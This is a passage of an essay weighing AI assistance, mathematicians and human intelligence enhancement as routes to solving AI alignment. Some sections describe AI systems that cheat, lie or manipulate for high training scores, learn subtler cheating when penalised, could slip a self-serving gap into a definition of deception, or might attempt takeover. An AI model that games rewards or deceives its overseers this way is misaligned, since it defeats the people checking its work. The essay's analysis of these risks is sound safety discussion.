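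This is the experience of two people, and they were using models weaker than the version of Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Similar judgements about mathematics now look doubtful. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that in February the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that mathematics was "quite safe". He had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea or concept. Within nine months, models had solved some of the most famous problems in the subject. Hairer may still be right about concepts, since mathematicians don't yet know whether the Riemann proof contains a new one.

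Levine's collection is a small sign that AI can help pose problems as well as solve them, but a hundred pages of problems are useful only if some of them matter. Researchers could test whether any do by mixing the AI-written problems with problems from experienced people and asking specialists to rank them by importance without knowing which were which. The specialists might be wrong, so a slower but better test would be to see which problems other people were still using a few years later.

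### The danger of using such a system

An AI system that could supply the missing concepts might be dangerous. To work out how minds form goals and how overseers can detect deception, it would need to know much of what it takes to build more powerful minds and to deceive overseers. It would also have to be built before anyone had solved alignment.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already automated mathematics, which might leave little time for alignment research. He argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks AI would have a roughly 50% chance of taking over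 if companies built it as quickly and easily as they could. These are one person's estimates, but Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI and helped invent one of the company's main training methods.

The danger is smaller when people can check the output without trusting the system. If alignment researchers write the statement of a theorem themselves, they can accept a machine-checked proof of it from almost any source. They can't check a definition this way. An untrustworthy system asked to define deception could leave out the kind it practises, and every theorem based on that definition would still be correct. AI help is therefore safest in the part of alignment research that most resembles mathematics, which is also where AI is already most capable.

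Refusing AI help altogether would be a mistake. The models that prove theorems in 2026 exist whether or not alignment researchers use them, and asking one to work on ARC's conjecture adds little to the risk. The argument applies mainly to building a more capable system in the hope that it will solve alignment. Christiano himself runs ARC, which Wiblin describes as working on a "theoretical backup plan" in case present methods fail completely. Its eight employees are trying to finish that plan before it is needed.

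### The case for human enhancement

Some researchers doubt that either recruits or machines will be enough. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, says he thinks that tripling all the alignment research he knows of from the past two decades still wouldn't come close to solving the problem. He has also found that pointing people at the parts that matter doesn't work. He calls human intelligence amplification "insanely underresearched" and would welcome mathematicians who want to work on it.

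Another commenter on the same post similarly concludes that the people now working on alignment don't seem capable of making progress, so society should stop research towards superintelligence and work on making humans more intelligent. The commenter thinks mathematicians should find this easy to appreciate, because they know how much people vary in ability and have benefited from their own.

Benson-Tilsen helped produce the field's best-known theorem, so he is well placed to judge the difficulty, but he is less sure why progress has been so slow. He suggests that people may not be intelligent enough, may rarely stay with a large unresolved question for years, or may be overconfident. He says the cause could be any or all of these, or something else. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make anyone more patient or less overconfident, but even Tao conceded that it would probably help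 a mathematician whose work habits stayed the same.

### Time and experiments

Enhancement may be too slow to help. A child born in 2030 would finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s, while Christiano thinks an attempted AI takeover could come as early as 2027. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but another commenter expects it never to happen because governments would ban the necessary experiments on people.

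Most advocates know this, which is why they usually want to halt AI development as well. But a 30-year halt would also give ordinary researchers 30 more years, and the serial work in Soares's example takes only 25. Enhancement is worth pursuing only if the problem would still be unsolved after that time. Benson-Tilsen's estimate implies that it might be, since 60 years of research at the average pace of the last two decades would not be enough. The field is now larger, though, so it would do that amount of work in less time.

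More able researchers would also gain less where experiments limit the pace of progress. The earlier formula, with r = −0.2, gives a rough estimate. Suppose enhancement made researchers' thinking worth ten times as much, with no additional experiments. Progress would be about 2.8 times as fast if experiments and thinking started out equally important (a = 0.5), and about 7.5 times as fast in work that is nearly all thinking (a = 0.1). If their thinking were worth only twice as much, progress would be about 1.4 and 1.9 times as fast, respectively.

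The formula probably understates the benefit for experimental work because it holds the value of each experiment constant, and a more able researcher might learn more from each one or avoid pointless ones. But Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggests that the well-defined part of this work is easy to automate, so it would be odd to spend thirty years raising better researchers to do it.

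Enhancement would presumably have helped most with the hardest stated problems in mathematics, because progress on them depended on peak ability rather than experiments, but AI reached those problems first. Globes reports that Tsimerman expects AI to be clearly better than people at solving mathematical problems within a few years. Enhanced mathematicians arriving in the 2050s would be useful as theorem provers only if AI had stopped improving, and probably only if people had also chosen not to use the models that already exist.

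### Definitions and trust

Advocates of enhancement can reply that alignment needs people more for deciding what the theorems should be about than for proving them. The blogger alkjash argues that, now that models can do the calculations, the main thing humans can add is "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and formal definitions. alkjash also claims that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. That may be true within mathematics, where they have long experience of which questions proved fruitful. But few questions in agent foundations have proved fruitful yet, so nobody has had much to train their taste on.

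Trust is a stronger reason to want more able people. Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of a safe agent, with a thousand pages of argument that it is the right one. Someone has to decide whether to rely on it, and asking another AI system only raises the same question about that system. People who could follow harder arguments could catch subtler mistakes. Society also has long experience of human motives and deception, but only a few years' experience of advanced AI. Enhanced people might have bad motives too, but they would grow up among other people who could get to know them.

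How much enhancing human reviewers would help depends on how much more able AI systems are than people. If a system is only slightly better than the best humans, an enhanced reviewer might be able to judge its work. If it is far better, even an enhanced reviewer will have to rely on methods such as debate, and ARC's and Irving's research would matter more than the reviewer's intelligence.

It would be easier to test this first with living mathematicians. Some are far better at mathematics than most alignment researchers, and some of these are about to spend a semester on alignment. If they find better definitions than the existing researchers have, that would be a good reason to want more people like them, and perhaps even more able people. If they don't, advocates could say that the problem needs more ability than anyone now has, or that a semester is too short for work that has to be done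 in sequence. Both replies would be reasonable, but neither would justify waiting until the 2050s to find out whether more able researchers help.
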